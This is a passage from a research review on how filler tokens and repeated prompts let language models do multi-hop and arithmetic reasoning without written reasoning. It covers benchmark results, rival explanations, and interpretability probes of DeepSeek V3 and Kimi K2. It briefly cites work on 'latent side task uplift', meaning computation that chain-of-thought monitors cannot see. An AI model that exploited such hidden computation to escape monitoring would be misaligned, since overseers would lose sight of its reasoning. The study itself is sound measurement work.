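To find out what makes multi-hop questions hard, Greenblatt also asked for sums of separate facts, such as the atomic number of silicon plus the number of peaks over 8,000 metres. A model can look up these facts at the same time because none depends on another. A sum of five facts therefore takes one round of lookups and then the addition, rather than the five lookups in a row needed for a chain of five.

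Models did better on sums of facts than on chains of the same length. Without filler, Gemini 3 Pro got 86.7% of sums of two facts right, against 46% of two-hop questions. The two tests used different facts, so some of this difference may come from how well Gemini knows them. The advantage was also smaller than Greenblatt had expected. He recalls thinking that models would get about half of the sums of five facts right, but they did worse.

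The errors on longer sums suggest that Gemini found most of the facts. With six facts and filler, its answer was within 10 of the correct total 75% of the time, even though the median total was 288. Its totals tended to be too low, especially with three or four facts, and Greenblatt suggests that it sometimes skips a number.

The results don't show filler helping more with sums than with chains, as it should if it helped only with parallel work. Filler raised Gemini's accuracy by 14 points on two-hop questions but by only 2.3 points, to 89.0%, on sums of two facts. Gemini had little room to improve on the sums, but DeepSeek V3 had plenty and gained just three points on similar sums in the tests by Brauer and colleagues. Filler did help substantially with Greenblatt's longer sums.

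### Looking facts up in the prompt

Greenblatt then removed the need to recall facts by giving Opus 4.5 a table for each hop, such as a list of years with the physics prizewinner for each. The model only had to find the matching entry in one table and use it to look up the next. When the prompt repeated the question and the tables, Opus 4.5 correctly answered every two-hop and three-hop question and more than 75% of the four-hop questions.

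The same model scores at or near chance on four-hop questions when it has to recall the facts. It evidently has enough layers to follow a four-link chain in some form, so a lack of layers doesn't fully explain the failure. Recalling a fact probably takes more layers than copying one from a table, and it can go wrong in more ways.

This test doesn't prove that the model does four lookups in a row, because the tables also allow a faster method. At the entry for 1912, the model could look up Hauptmann's birthday in the next table, whether or not the question needs it. If it did this for every entry at once, it could combine neighbouring lookups in pairs and finish all four in two rounds, much like combining neighbouring shuffles in the cup problem.

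### How filler could help without adding depth

The results for Opus 4 show that filler can help with dependent steps, but not that it increases the maximum length of a chain of such steps. Greenblatt had already made this distinction in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*.

Filler tokens could help by giving the model more attempts at each lookup. Without them, the model has only a few positions before the answer where it can retrieve 86 clearly, whereas counting to 300 gives it hundreds. Each hop would then be more likely to succeed, or would succeed in an earlier layer, leaving more layers for the next hop.

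The counting numbers might also help in a way that dots can't, because the numbers from 1 to 300 include 86. The model could recall radon at the position of "86" while it works out Tesla's age elsewhere, and the answer position would then only have to pick out the right number. Two sequential lookups would become two parallel lookups followed by a match. This can't be the whole explanation, because copies of the question contain no "86" and worked about as well. Running the same questions with dots would show how much the numbers matter.

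Accuracy alone can't distinguish between these explanations. Brauer and colleagues looked for intermediate results inside models, including on their systems of equations. A later section covers what they found.

Solving problems with more operations doesn't prove that a model can compute more steps in sequence either. According to *Preliminary explorations on latent side task uplift*, Opus 4.5 solved about half of arithmetic problems with five operations when it answered after one line of irrelevant output. After 240 lines, it solved about half of problems with six operations. The model may already have had enough layers for six operations but made too many mistakes when it had only one line of output.

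### Leo Gao's forecast questions

In January 2023, the AI researcher Leo Gao predicted that language models would keep struggling to combine facts without writing out their reasoning. He set up two questions on Manifold, a prediction market site, about what models would be able to do by 2026. In the easier one, a model must add the atomic number of uranium to the age at which the mathematician Leonhard Euler died. In the harder one, it must name the element whose atomic number is Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube.

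The easier question requires adding two independent facts, and both Gemini 3 Pro and Opus 4.5 got it right in all 128 of Greenblatt's attempts. The harder question adds a step that depends on the sum. Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 got it wrong every time, while Gemini 3 Pro got it right 20% of the time without filler and 80% with it.

That is the largest effect of filler in Greenblatt's study, but it comes from a single question. On a larger set of questions of the same form, Gemini got 36.0% right with filler, and Opus 4.5 got 7.3% with five copies of the problem. Gao's question is probably easier than most of that set because the number of faces on a cube is small and familiar. The 20% may also be too low, since Gemini often gave invalid responses on the larger set when it had no filler.

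Greenblatt's test didn't fully follow Gao's terms. Gao had asked about answers at temperature zero, where the model always picks its most probable next token, but Gemini consistently reasoned at that temperature when given Greenblatt's prompt. At a temperature of 0.3, Gemini got all eight attempts right, not counting responses with reasoning, which Greenblatt discarded. Gao's terms probably didn't allow solved examples in the prompt either, though on the harder question a longer prefill could replace them. Greenblatt concluded that Gao's prediction was wrong and that both markets should resolve to yes.

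### Multi-hop tests since January 2026

Newer models have passed the four-hop limit without any filler. Subramani, in *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, compared OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with its GPT-5.6 Sol on 24 prompts, many of them newly made up. One group of questions asks about an airport that bears an inventor's name. The model has to count the letters in the inventor's surname and name the element with that atomic number. The questions differ in how they identify the city that the airport serves, and each row of the table adds a step to the one above:

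| How the question identifies the city | Astra | Sol |
|---|---|---|
| By name (Belgrade) | 100% | 30% |
| Last capital down the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| Last capital down the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| Last capital down the longest river through Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

Subramani estimates Astra's limit at roughly four or five hops when some of the facts are fairly obscure, and Sol's at two or three. The test was informal, with 20 or 50 attempts per question, but the API reported no reasoning tokens for any attempt. One of Gao's markets was still open at the time and stood at 68%.

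Subramani suspects that Astra does so well because it is a looped model, which would give it several chances to retrieve a fact from the same layers. Looping would also mean that a result from a late layer could go back to an earlier one, which would solve the problem of facts stored in the wrong order. But Astra's design isn't certain, and Raschka writes of "architecture rumors" in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers*.

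*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026) tested Astra with filler on a lookup task with up to ten hops. GPT-5.5 had scored 63% on this task without filler, but Astra scored 100%, so filler could not raise its score. Filler did help on "hash", a task the post includes among those that require serial reasoning. Astra solved 20.4% of the hash problems without filler, and gained 3.9 percentage points from counting to 100 and 4.5 from counting to 1,000.

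## Is the gain extra computation or a side effect of a changed prompt?

Adding filler gives a model more positions at which to compute, but it also changes the prompt, and language models are sensitive to small prompt changes. A gain from filler therefore doesn't prove that the model used the filler positions to work on the question.

Written reasoning also adds tokens, so it raises a similar doubt. *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (Wang and Reid, 2026) compared shorter and longer reasoning from the same model on the same question, and concluded that content matters rather than length. Filler has no content, so its gains must have a different explanation.

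### The rival explanations and what they predict

The simplest alternative to extra computation is that the prompt's wording encourages the model. Greenblatt told the models that the filler gave them extra space, which might suggest that the problem is hard and that he expects a correct answer.

Another possible explanation is that filler changes what the model attends to. The attention weights at each position add up to 1, so attention to filler reduces attention to other tokens. Some tokens, called attention sinks, do little except absorb attention. Filler after the question also puts more distance between the question and the answer, which can affect how strongly the answer position attends to the question.

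Filler might also shift the network's activations in a direction that happens to help with many questions. Finally, it might change the form of the output. A model that writes a sentence when the test expects a bare number gets no credit, even if it could have found the number.

These explanations predict different results in three tests:

| Explanation | Filler promised but not given | Filler before the question | Filler that can't attend to the question |
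|---|---|---|---|
| Work on the question at the filler positions | No gain | No gain | No gain |
| Encouraging wording | Gain | Gain | Gain |
| Redirected attention or shifted activations | No gain | Gain | Gain |
| More distance between question and answer | No gain | No gain | Gain |
| Changed form of output | No gain | Possible gain | Possible gain |

### Changing the description of the filler

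A commenter on *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* suggested describing the filler as a distraction. Greenblatt tried this and some other wordings with Claude Opus 4.5 on his 907 competition problems:

| Prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No filler, and no mention of any | 45.2% |
| Filler promised but not given | 45.8% |
| Filler given, described as extra space | 51.1% |
| Filler given, with no description | 50.4% |
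| Filler given, described as "distractor tokens" | 51.1% |

When the prompt promised filler but included none, the model solved about five more problems out of 907, which is well within the noise. Real filler raised the score by between five and six points, whatever the prompt called it. Greenblatt tested only one model this way, though he strongly expected the same result from Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.

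Baherwani and colleagues also tested Opus 4.5 with filler that the prompt didn't mention. Its accuracy on multiplication was 80.8%, compared with 80.7% when the prompt mentioned the filler.

Leviathan and colleagues found no gain from full stops, and their instruction to ignore the full stops could explain this. Greenblatt's result makes that explanation less likely, although he tested a newer model.

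The wording of the prompt therefore doesn't explain the gain for Opus 4.5. But the filler itself could act as a cue, since a line of numbers after every solved example might make the model answer differently even if the prompt never mentions the numbers.

### Moving the filler in front of the question

If filler is only a cue, it should also work before the question, where the model can attend to it just as easily. The model can't use filler there to work on the question, because the question comes later.

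Baherwani and colleagues compared the two positions using the word "pause", repeated many times. This is an ordinary word that Opus 4.5 already knew, not a pause token with its own trained embedding. These are its accuracies in percent, with ten solved examples in the prompt:

| Filler | Multiplication | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.8 | 45.8 |
| Before the question | 73.4 | 44.2 |
| After the question | 80.7 | 52.5 |
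| After the question, written by the model | 82.0 | 53.5 |

Filler placed before the question raised accuracy by 1.6 points on one task and lowered it by 1.6 on the other. Each score has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so these changes are no sign of a real effect. Filler placed after the question added 8.9 points on multiplication and 6.7 on arithmetic. DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 also gained nothing from filler before the question.

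This is good evidence against a general boost from having filler anywhere in the prompt. It doesn't rule out the distance explanation, because only filler after the question separates the question from the answer. However, Opus 4.5 gains about as much from repeats of the problem, and the last repeat is right next to the answer. Distance could therefore explain the gain from filler but not the almost identical gain from repeats.

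### Shifted activations

Shi, Wan and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed alternative explanation in *Meaningless Tokens, Meaningful Gains*. They inserted slashes between the system prompt (the general instructions at the start) and the question, then let the models reason in writing. All six models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, improved by 0.3 to 2.6 points on MATH-500, a set of 500 math problems, and by 0.2 to 5.2 points on the 2024 AIME, an American competition with only 30 problems.

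The slashes came before the question, so the models can't have worked on it there. Shi and colleagues propose that the slashes change how the model processes the question itself:

1. In the first layer, the question's tokens pay a little attention to the slashes. Every slash has nearly the same value vector, so the result of the attention step becomes λ × (the old result) + *b*, where *b* is a small shift. If the slashes take 5% of the attention, λ is 0.95.
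2. This result goes into the layer's small neural network, where many of the internal numbers, called activations, are close to zero. The change moves some of them further from zero.
3. Digits, operators such as plus signs, and conjunctions have the most activations near zero. Shi and colleagues think that these tokens matter most for reasoning, and that larger activations represent them better.

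To test this, they removed the slashes and moved some near-zero activations away from zero by random amounts. Llama 3.1 8B scored 43.0% on MATH-500 normally, 44.9% with meaningless tokens and 45.8% with the altered activations. A Qwen math model with 7 billion parameters scored 72.4%, 75.0% and 73.4% under the same conditions. If the gains from altering activations are real, they don't require extra positions.

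But the gains are small and depend heavily on the settings. Slashes raised the Qwen model's score to 75.0%, while question marks lowered it to 69.6%, even though Shi and colleagues had picked the best length for each. Altering the activations helped only for some combinations of its two settings. The paper reports Llama's MATH-500 score *without* meaningless tokens as 35.4%, 41.8% and 43.0% in different places, a spread larger than any of the gains on that test.

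Even if the explanation is right for these models, it doesn't fit the results for Opus 4.5. Filler after a question can't change the vectors at the question's positions, because those positions come earlier. The filler in the solved examples comes before the question and could change those vectors, but then filler directly before the question should help too.

The two effects also differ in which tokens work. Shi and colleagues found that repeating the word "he" 55 times helped but a random sentence didn't, and they attribute this to the sentence's more varied value vectors. Opus 4.5 gained as much from 300 words of lorem ipsum, which are also varied, as from counting. When Shi and colleagues put the meaningless tokens at the end of the prompt, accuracy fell to zero because the model repeated them instead of answering.

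### Seventeen kinds of filler

If a filler position is simply a blank place to work, the kind of filler shouldn't matter much. Baherwani and colleagues tested this with 17 kinds:

- **Numbers:** counting, Fibonacci numbers, primes, squares, digits of pi and random numbers.
- **Words and letters:** number words, the alphabet, the NATO alphabet, animals, fruits, colours, US states, lorem ipsum and the word "pause".
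- **Other tokens:** ellipses and random strings such as "xQ7".

With ten solved examples, almost all of the fillers helped Opus 4.5 and none hurt it, but the gains varied. Counting added 11.2 points on arithmetic and "pause" added 6.7. Random strings helped with arithmetic but not with multiplication.

For Qwen3-235B, the best kind of filler for multiplication depended on the number of solved examples. Without examples, fillers such as random numbers and digits of pi lowered accuracy the most, but they were among the best with five or ten examples, where the fillers that had worked best without examples became the worst. In one set of runs, counting raised accuracy from 57.3% to 60.9% without examples and lowered it from 70.3% to 67.9% with ten.

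The number of positions alone can't explain this reversal. Part of the explanation may be that, without examples, the model has to infer what should follow a list of animals or a string of digits, and what it infers depends on the kind of filler. Solved examples show that a short answer comes next.

The spread of the results fits this idea. With 100 filler tokens and no examples, the effects of the 17 kinds of filler had a standard deviation of 5.2 points. With ten examples it was only 1.2 points, so the ranking may be partly chance. At another filler length, all 17 kinds helped with ten examples, by an average of 2.1 points with a standard deviation of 0.5. Extra computation would produce a small gain that hardly depends on the kind of filler.

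The order of the tokens can matter too. Brauer and colleagues gave DeepSeek V3 shuffled versions of the counting numbers and the alphabet as filler, with the same number of tokens as the ordered versions. On sums such as Mozart's age at death plus 93, accuracy levelled off about ten points lower than with ordered filler. The model may use less of its capacity to process a familiar sequence, leaving more for the question, but nobody has tested this.

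### When filler breaks the answer format

Qwen3.5-397B, the model that gave long outputs after filler made of words, shows how much filler can change the form of the output. It solved 90.6% of multiplication problems with ten examples and no filler, when Baherwani and colleagues ran it on their own machines. These are the changes in its score with 100 filler tokens:

| Filler | Change in points |
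|---|---|
| Fibonacci numbers | +1.5 |
| Ellipses | +1.4 |
| Digits of pi | +1.2 |
| Counting | −1.4 |
| Squares | −9.8 |
| Primes | −10.0 |
| Random numbers | −16.0 |
| Alphabet | −16.3 |
| The word "pause" | −78.9 |
| Random strings | −89.1 |
| Other words (seven kinds) | −89.7 to −90.6 |

The model could still multiply, but it didn't follow the short format of the solved examples. When Baherwani and colleagues mixed animals with Fibonacci numbers, 25% animals was enough to make the outputs so long that the server timed out.

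Without any solved examples, the same model scored 0% in every condition, including the one without filler. This is probably another problem with the format, since it did well with ten examples.

Jang and colleagues saw a milder version of this in smaller models. Accuracy fell when they put the filler after "Answer:" instead of before it, because a model that has just processed a long row of spaces is likely to predict another space.

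Filler could also produce a false gain by making a model more likely to answer in the expected format. Researchers could check for this by reporting how many answers had the right format in each condition.

A related problem is that a model may start reasoning in words. When Baherwani and colleagues asked Opus 4.5 to count before answering arithmetic problems, it wrote out some reasoning in 61% of its outputs. They discarded those outputs, but the model reasoned more often on hard problems, so the remaining problems were easier than average. It scored 67.4% on them, compared with 58.3% and 57.0% in two setups that almost eliminated written reasoning.

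About ten points of the apparent gain therefore came from the choice of which answers to count. That choice can't explain the remaining 11 or 12 points over the 45.8% baseline. The same fix isn't possible for Opus 4.6, which reasoned in 90% of its outputs, so its 30-point gain in the comparison of 13 models is probably mostly an artefact.

### Order, patching and probing in Qwen3-235B

Baherwani and colleagues also looked inside Qwen3-235B while it counted the variables in a piece of code, a task on which all 17 kinds of filler helped. They used 100 filler tokens and ten examples, and compared animal names, which helped a lot, with Fibonacci numbers, which helped only a little.

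Fifty filler tokens of animals followed by fifty of Fibonacci numbers gave most of the gain that animals alone gave. The reverse order did worse than Fibonacci numbers alone. The early filler positions seem to matter more than the late ones, perhaps because every later position can attend to them. The order wouldn't matter if each position added the same amount of useful computation.

Next came activation patching, which copies internal vectors from one run of a model into another to find out which of them affect the answer. They ran the model with Fibonacci numbers, but at a chosen layer replaced the vectors at the filler positions with those from a run with animals. They then calculated how much of the difference in accuracy this recovered:

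recovery = (patched − Fibonacci) / (animals − Fibonacci)

If the model scored 60% with Fibonacci numbers and 70% with animals, a patched run that scored 69% would have a recovery of 0.9. The actual results were:

| Patched layer | Recovery |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 0.93 |
| 20 | 1.11 |
| 30 | 1.14 |
| 40 | 0.79 |
| 50 | 0.54 |
| 60 | 0.40 |
| 70 | −0.13 |
| 80 | −0.07 |
| 90 | −0.06 |

Baherwani and colleagues conclude that the benefit arises in the early layers. But a patch at layer 0 is almost the same as replacing the Fibonacci numbers with animals in the prompt, so it should recover nearly everything no matter which layers the benefit arises in.

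The fall in recovery between layers 30 and 70 is more informative. A patch at layer 70 cannot affect information that other positions took from the filler in lower layers. If it recovers nothing, the useful information must already have reached those positions, mostly in the middle layers. Patching a single filler position had no meaningful effect at any layer, so the benefit must depend on many positions.

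Patching can't show whether the filler vectors contained anything about the code, since a general shift caused by animal names would give the same pattern. For that, Baherwani and colleagues used linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict something from a model's internal vectors. Their probes averaged the vectors across the filler positions and tried to predict the correct number of variables. Chance was 20%, and the probes' accuracies in percent were:

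| Layer | No filler | Animals | Fibonacci |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| 15 | 48.7 | 59.3 | 50.0 |
| 30 | 53.3 | 67.3 | 54.0 |
| 60 | 56.7 | 65.3 | 53.3 |
| 75 | 56.0 | 70.0 | 54.7 |
| 90 | 48.0 | 69.3 | 44.7 |

At layer 0, the filler vectors are the same for every question, so the probe can only guess. By layer 15, they contain information about this particular piece of code, and more of it when the filler is animals. All the accuracies match whole numbers of correct answers out of 150. If the test had 150 problems, each accuracy has a standard error of about four points, small compared with the 14-point lead of animals over no filler at layer 75.

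This is evidence that the filler positions contain information specific to the question, and that they contain more of it when the filler helps more. Baherwani and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't prove the model uses the information to answer. A probe can detect information that the rest of the model doesn't use.

### A gain from filler that can't attend to the question

The most direct test is to use attention masking to stop the filler positions from attending to the question, and see whether the gain disappears. The mask leaves all other attention unchanged, so the answer position can still attend to both the question and the filler.

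Baherwani and colleagues tried this with Qwen3-235B on multiplication, with counting as filler and no solved examples:

| Condition | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No filler | 57.3% |
| Filler | 60.9% |
| Filler that can't attend to anything before it | 60.7% |

Almost all of the gain remained when the filler was masked. The log-probability of the correct answer rose by 0.63 with ordinary filler and 0.64 with masked filler. The mask prevented the filler vectors from depending on which numbers the model had to multiply, so the model can't have done any of the multiplication there. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that the gain may come from redirected attention or changed positions. Because the prompt contained no examples, the filler may also have affected the form of the output.

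They then blocked the filler from attending to individual parts of the prompt. In these runs, counting raised accuracy from about 42% to between 47% and 51%. Blocking attention to the question lowered accuracy by 0.9 points, and blocking attention between filler positions lowered it by 2.7. With random numbers as filler and ten examples, blocking attention to the question raised accuracy by 0.5 points. Blocking the solved examples and the system prompt lowered it the most, by 1.5 and 1.9 points.

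Most of these differences are too small to interpret. Unmasked counting filler scored from 47.2% to 50.8% in different runs of the same test, so a change of two or three points could easily be noise. It is also unclear why the baseline of 42% is so far below the 57.3% of the earlier test without examples. Still, blocking the question never removed more than a small part of the gain in these runs.

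This is the strongest evidence against the simple account, but it comes from a task on which Qwen3-235B benefits little from filler. Baherwani and colleagues didn't use masks on the variable-counting task, where their probes found information about the question at the filler positions. Outsiders can't run the test on Opus 4.5 because its weights aren't public.

### Different causes in different models

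The evidence of question-specific computation is strongest for DeepSeek V3. Brauer and colleagues moved the stored keys and values at the filler positions from one question to another, which pushed the model's answer towards the answer to the first question. A general boost from a changed prompt can't do that, because it would be the same for every question.

For Opus 4.5, the evidence comes only from its answers, but it also suggests that the gain comes from extra computation. The gain doesn't depend on the wording, it requires filler after the question, and it appears with lorem ipsum and repeats as well as counting. No single rival explanation accounts for all of this, although some combination of redirected attention and distance might. Kimi K2 also gains only from filler after the question.

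Filler seems to help Qwen3-235B in more than one way. On multiplication without examples, most or all of the gain comes from something other than extra computation on the question. On variable counting, the model may well do useful computation at the filler positions, but the experiments don't prove it. The clearest effect of filler on Qwen3.5-397B is damage to its answer format, and its best gain of 1.5 points is too small to support much of a conclusion about computation.

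Shi and colleagues inserted tokens before the question, so the gains in the small models they tested can't come from computation at those positions. Jang and colleagues put their filler after the question, where extra computation is possible. But their prompts had no solved examples, the condition in which Qwen3-235B gained from filler that couldn't attend to the question, so the changed prompt could also explain their gains.

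## What happens inside the model at the filler positions?

DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 have public weights, so outsiders can study what happens at their filler positions in some detail. Brauer and colleagues recorded the vectors at every filler position, worked out which numbers and names they contained, and then moved the vectors between questions to see whether the answers changed. When DeepSeek V3 adds two atomic numbers, the first number shows up mostly at early filler positions and the second at later ones, and the sum appears in the last layers before the answer.

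Other models may work differently, since Baherwani and colleagues found no single mechanism in Qwen3-235B.

### Four tasks with known steps in the middle

To look for a hidden step, one has to know what it should be. Brauer and colleagues therefore chose questions that lead through a specific number or name which appears in neither the question nor the answer:

| Task | Example | Hidden values | Answer |
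|---|---|---|---|
| One-fact addition | The atomic number of silicon plus 62 | 14 | 76 |
| Two-fact addition | The atomic number of iridium plus that of bromine | 77 and 35 | 112 |
| Letter position | The second letter of the element with atomic number 35 | bromine | r |
| System of equations | *bec* = 50 and *cad* = 2 × *bec* − 21. What is 2 × *cad* − 29? | 100, 79 and 158 | 129 |

For one-fact addition, they collected 319 facts, such as ages at death, atomic numbers and the number of letters in various alphabets. They asked the model for each fact by itself and kept only those it got right at least three times out of four. Failure to recall the fact therefore can't explain most wrong sums.

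The equations don't require any recall. Each problem defines five variables with nonsense names, some of them irrelevant to the question, so the model has to follow the names instead of using the most recent numbers.

The uplift varied a lot between tasks. DeepSeek V3 gained 3 points on two-fact addition, about 18 on one-fact addition and 30 on the equations. Kimi K2 gained 18 points, but on an easier version of the equations, where every multiplier was 2 and the numbers to add or subtract were smaller.

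Surprisingly, the equations gained ten times as many points as the atomic-number questions. A model can look up two atomic numbers in parallel, which should suit filler well, whereas the equations take four operations in a row.

### The logit lens

At the end of a forward pass, the model multiplies its final vector by a fixed matrix to get a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. In 2020, the blogger nostalgebraist applied the same matrix to vectors from the middle layers of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. This method is called the logit lens, and *interpreting GPT* describes the results.

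The readings mostly made sense. The lowest layers often gave nonsense, the next ones gave words of roughly the right kind, and the guesses then converged on the final prediction. After the words "model with 175", for example, the top guess in the middle of the network was "million", before the model settled on a comma. (The text actually continued with "billion".)

The lens works because each layer adds its result to the residual stream instead of replacing what is there, so the layers tend to use the same directions for the same things. If a direction in the last layer makes the model write "77", a vector that points the same way ten layers earlier probably has something to do with 77. This isn't guaranteed, because a network could do the same computation with its coordinates rotated at every layer, and the lens would then show gibberish. Nostalgebraist warned that the lens shows only part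 of what is going on in a model.

The lens is well suited to filler because the token after a dot is usually another dot. If the model only predicted the next token at these positions, the readings should converge on a dot. A reading of "77" before they converge suggests that the model is also computing something else.

Bharadwaj (2024), in *Understanding Hidden Computations in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, used the lens on a four-layer, 34-million-parameter model trained on 3SUM with filler. In the first two layers, the top readings at the filler positions were mostly numbers from the problem and its intermediate calculations. Filler tokens began to replace these in the third layer. In the fourth, filler was the top reading and a number was often second. Bharadwaj concluded that the model does its calculations in the early layers and then overwrites them with the dot it has to produce.

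Bharadwaj also made the model write its top-ranked non-filler token at each position, which produced readable reasoning steps. These steps may be a new chain of thought rather than one the model had computed over the filler. Half of the training examples had written steps in place of filler, so the model had already learned to write them, and each token it wrote was fed back in as input.

It's also unclear whether this model needed its filler. The written steps in its training data were step-dependent, and Pfau and colleagues' models mostly failed to learn to use dots from steps of that kind. The lists this model was given had only seven inputs, and Pfau and colleagues' models could solve lists of six without filler.

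### One sum in DeepSeek V3

Suppose a model has to add the atomic numbers of iridium (77) and bromine (35). The prompt contains the question, the label "Filler:", ten dots, and the label "Answer:", in that order.

Attention weights show where information could flow. Brauer and colleagues measured them on 100 one-fact questions for each kind of filler, and found that the filler positions attend to the question and the answer position attends to the filler. At layer 40 of about 60, the answer position gave 15.8% of its attention directly to the question when there was no filler, but only 3% to 4% when there was. This drop suggests that the filler relays information from the question to the answer, but it is weak evidence by itself because any extra tokens would take some attention away from the question.

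The logit lens shows what the relay might carry. The table covers the 244 sums out of 1,000 that DeepSeek V3 got right with ten dots, and gives the position and layer where each value was clearest. The last column is the share of those sums in which the value was the top-ranked whole number at that position and layer.

| Value | Position | Layer | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| First atomic number (77) | The label "Filler:" | 50 | 78.7% |
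| Second atomic number (35) | One of the dots | 51 | 57.8% |
| Sum (112) | The answer position | 59 | 88.5% |

The first number is clearest at the label rather than at a dot. The label follows the question and is the same in every prompt, so it acts as another filler token.

The model processes all the dots in parallel, so the steps of the computation are ordered by layer rather than by position. It recalls 77 at one position and 35 at another, both around layer 50, and their sum appears eight or nine layers later.

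Without filler, more of this computation has to happen at the answer position. In correct answers without filler, the lens still showed the sum there, but the two atomic numbers were fainter and weren't laid out at separate positions. The separate layout also appeared in Kimi K2, and when the filler consisted of counting numbers or 50 dots.

The readings include words as well as numbers, and some are in Chinese, since both models come from Chinese companies. In one example, evidently about boron (element 5) and neptunium (element 93), the strongest readings across the filler positions included the Chinese character for boron, "Neptune", "93" and "5". They also included "Californ", and californium is element 98, the sum of 5 and 93. This could be a coincidence, because the names of heavy elements tend to occur together and uranium was also among the readings.

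### Two checks on the readings

Brauer and colleagues fit both models on three or four graphics processors by using quantized copies, in which most of the weights are rounded to 4 bits. This rounding could distort the internal vectors, so they repeated the two-fact analysis on DeepSeek's own 8-bit version. The first number and the sum were clearest at the same positions as before, and the second number was clearest four positions later. Both atomic numbers were among the ten top-ranked numbers in 63.6% of correct answers, compared with 63.1% for the 4-bit copy. They didn't repeat every analysis at the higher precision.

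The other check addressed the logit lens's assumption that all layers use the same coordinates. The Jacobian lens, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), drops this assumption. For each layer, it estimates how a small change to the vector would affect the final layer at the same and later positions, averaged over many prompts. It then converts the result into tokens. This makes some earlier layers readable where the logit lens shows only noise.

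For DeepSeek V3's sums, the Jacobian lens gave almost the same results as the earlier lens. Each value was clearest at the same position and layer, and the shares changed by at most two percentage points. The two lenses aren't fully independent, though, since both convert vectors to tokens with the same matrix.

### When the answer is wrong

DeepSeek V3 still got 756 of the 1,000 sums wrong with ten dots. To see where these went wrong, Brauer and colleagues added up the lens readings over all the filler positions. The table shows how often the correct values were among the two top-ranked numbers, in percent:

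| | DeepSeek V3: right answers | Wrong answers | Kimi K2: right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both atomic numbers | 34.0 | 55.4 | 72.4 | 81.8 |
| The correct sum | 21.7 | 2.0 | 11.2 | 0.7 |

The atomic numbers are easier to find in the top two places when the answer is wrong, because the sum often takes up one of those places when the answer is right.

A model that is about to write 113 wouldn't necessarily have the correct sum, 112, in its vectors, so the missing sum is partly to be expected. The presence of both atomic numbers is more informative, because it shows that the model usually recalls 77 and 35 correctly and then fails to add them.

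This may be why filler adds only three points on this task. More positions give the model more places to recall facts, but recall was mostly working already. By the same reasoning, the gain on one-fact addition should also be small, but DeepSeek V3 gained 18 points there. The hidden fact was among the top two numbers in 72% of its wrong answers and 81% of its right ones on that task, so recall was rarely the problem there either.

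On questions about capital cities, recall fails more often when the model answers incorrectly. The capital's name was among the top two words in 58% of cases when DeepSeek V3 gave the correct letter, and in 48% when it gave a wrong one. For Kimi K2, the figures were 58% and 42%. Some of these mistakes probably happen because the model never recalls the city. There was no comparable drop for the names of chemical elements.

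### Moving the filler from one question to another

A lens can show that a vector contains 77, but not that the model uses it. To test this, Brauer and colleagues transplanted parts of the KV cache from one question to another. With two one-fact questions, the procedure is:

1. Run the model on a donor question, such as silicon plus 62, and keep its cache. The answer is 76.
2. Run it on a target question, such as oxygen plus 30. The answer is 38.
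3. In every layer, replace the target's keys and values at the filler positions with the donor's.
4. Let the model answer.

The question still comes from the target. The model should still answer 38 if the filler positions hold nothing specific to a question, but its answer should move towards 76 if it relies on what they hold.

Brauer and colleagues used 500 random pairs for each kind of filler on one-fact addition, and also did transplants on the equations. The table shows where the donor's answer ranked among the roughly 129,000 tokens the model could write next, and how often it became the model's actual answer:

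| Task | Rank before | Rank after | Full swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-fact addition | 96 | 11 | 13% |
| System of equations | 236 | 15 | 6.4% |

The donor's answer becomes much more likely on both tasks, so the model does use question-specific information stored at the filler positions. But it seldom switches completely to the donor's answer. This may be because the answer position can still attend to the target's question and do some of the work itself, as it must when there is no filler. The model might also combine the two questions. If it took silicon's 14 from the transplanted filler and added 30 from its own question, it would answer 44, which doesn't count as a swap even though the model used the filler.

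The equation result matters more, because filler nearly doubles DeepSeek V3's accuracy on the equations. On two-fact addition, the model does almost as well without filler, so it could be using the dots for work it would otherwise do at the answer position, with little benefit. That explanation is less plausible for the equations, where filler raises accuracy by 30 points and the model's answers depend on what is stored at the filler positions.

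### Only some of the dots matter

The transplants also test the logit lens. If the lens correctly identifies which dots hold the first atomic number, transplanting only those dots should have nearly the same effect as transplanting all of them.

Brauer and colleagues ran this test on two-fact addition with 50 dots, which made 53 filler positions. They counted a position as holding a number if, in at least one layer, that number ranked first in more than 15% of correct answers. Twelve positions held the first number and 16 held the second, and a position could hold both.

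They then paired questions that differed in only one element. If the target is iridium plus bromine (112) and the donor is gold plus bromine (114), only the first number differs, so any move towards 114 must come from the difference between iridium and gold. These are the numbers of places by which the donor's answer rose:

| Transplanted positions | First number differs | Second number differs |
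|---|---|---|
| All 53 | 70 | 58 |
| Only those that hold the number (12 or 16) | 65 | 49 |
| Only the others (41 or 37) | 12 | 12 |

The 12 positions that hold the first number accounted for 93% of the effect of transplanting all 53, and the 16 that hold the second accounted for 85%. Transplanting the other 41 positions had little effect on the first number and never produced a full swap. So the lens correctly identified the dots that the model's answer depends on. Even transplanting all 53 positions rarely produced a full swap, with rates of 7.4% for the first number and 2.8% for the second.

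Each atomic number appears at a dozen or more positions, which also fits the idea that filler gives the model more attempts at each lookup. However, some of these appearances could be copies passed from one position to another instead of separate attempts.

### How this differs from written reasoning

Brauer and colleagues compared lens readings for the two ways of answering and found different patterns. This suggests that the dots don't work like a silent chain of thought that has 77 at one dot, 35 at the next and 112 at a third.

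When a model reasons in writing, the steps follow one another along the text, and each written step restarts the computation from the first layer. With filler, the steps appear in the same order of depth as in an ordinary single pass, so a result that depends on an earlier one appears in a higher layer. The dots spread this computation over more positions without restarting it.

The theory predicts this for a standard transformer. In the two-fact example, the sum becomes readable at layer 59, which leaves almost no layers for a later step that uses the sum.

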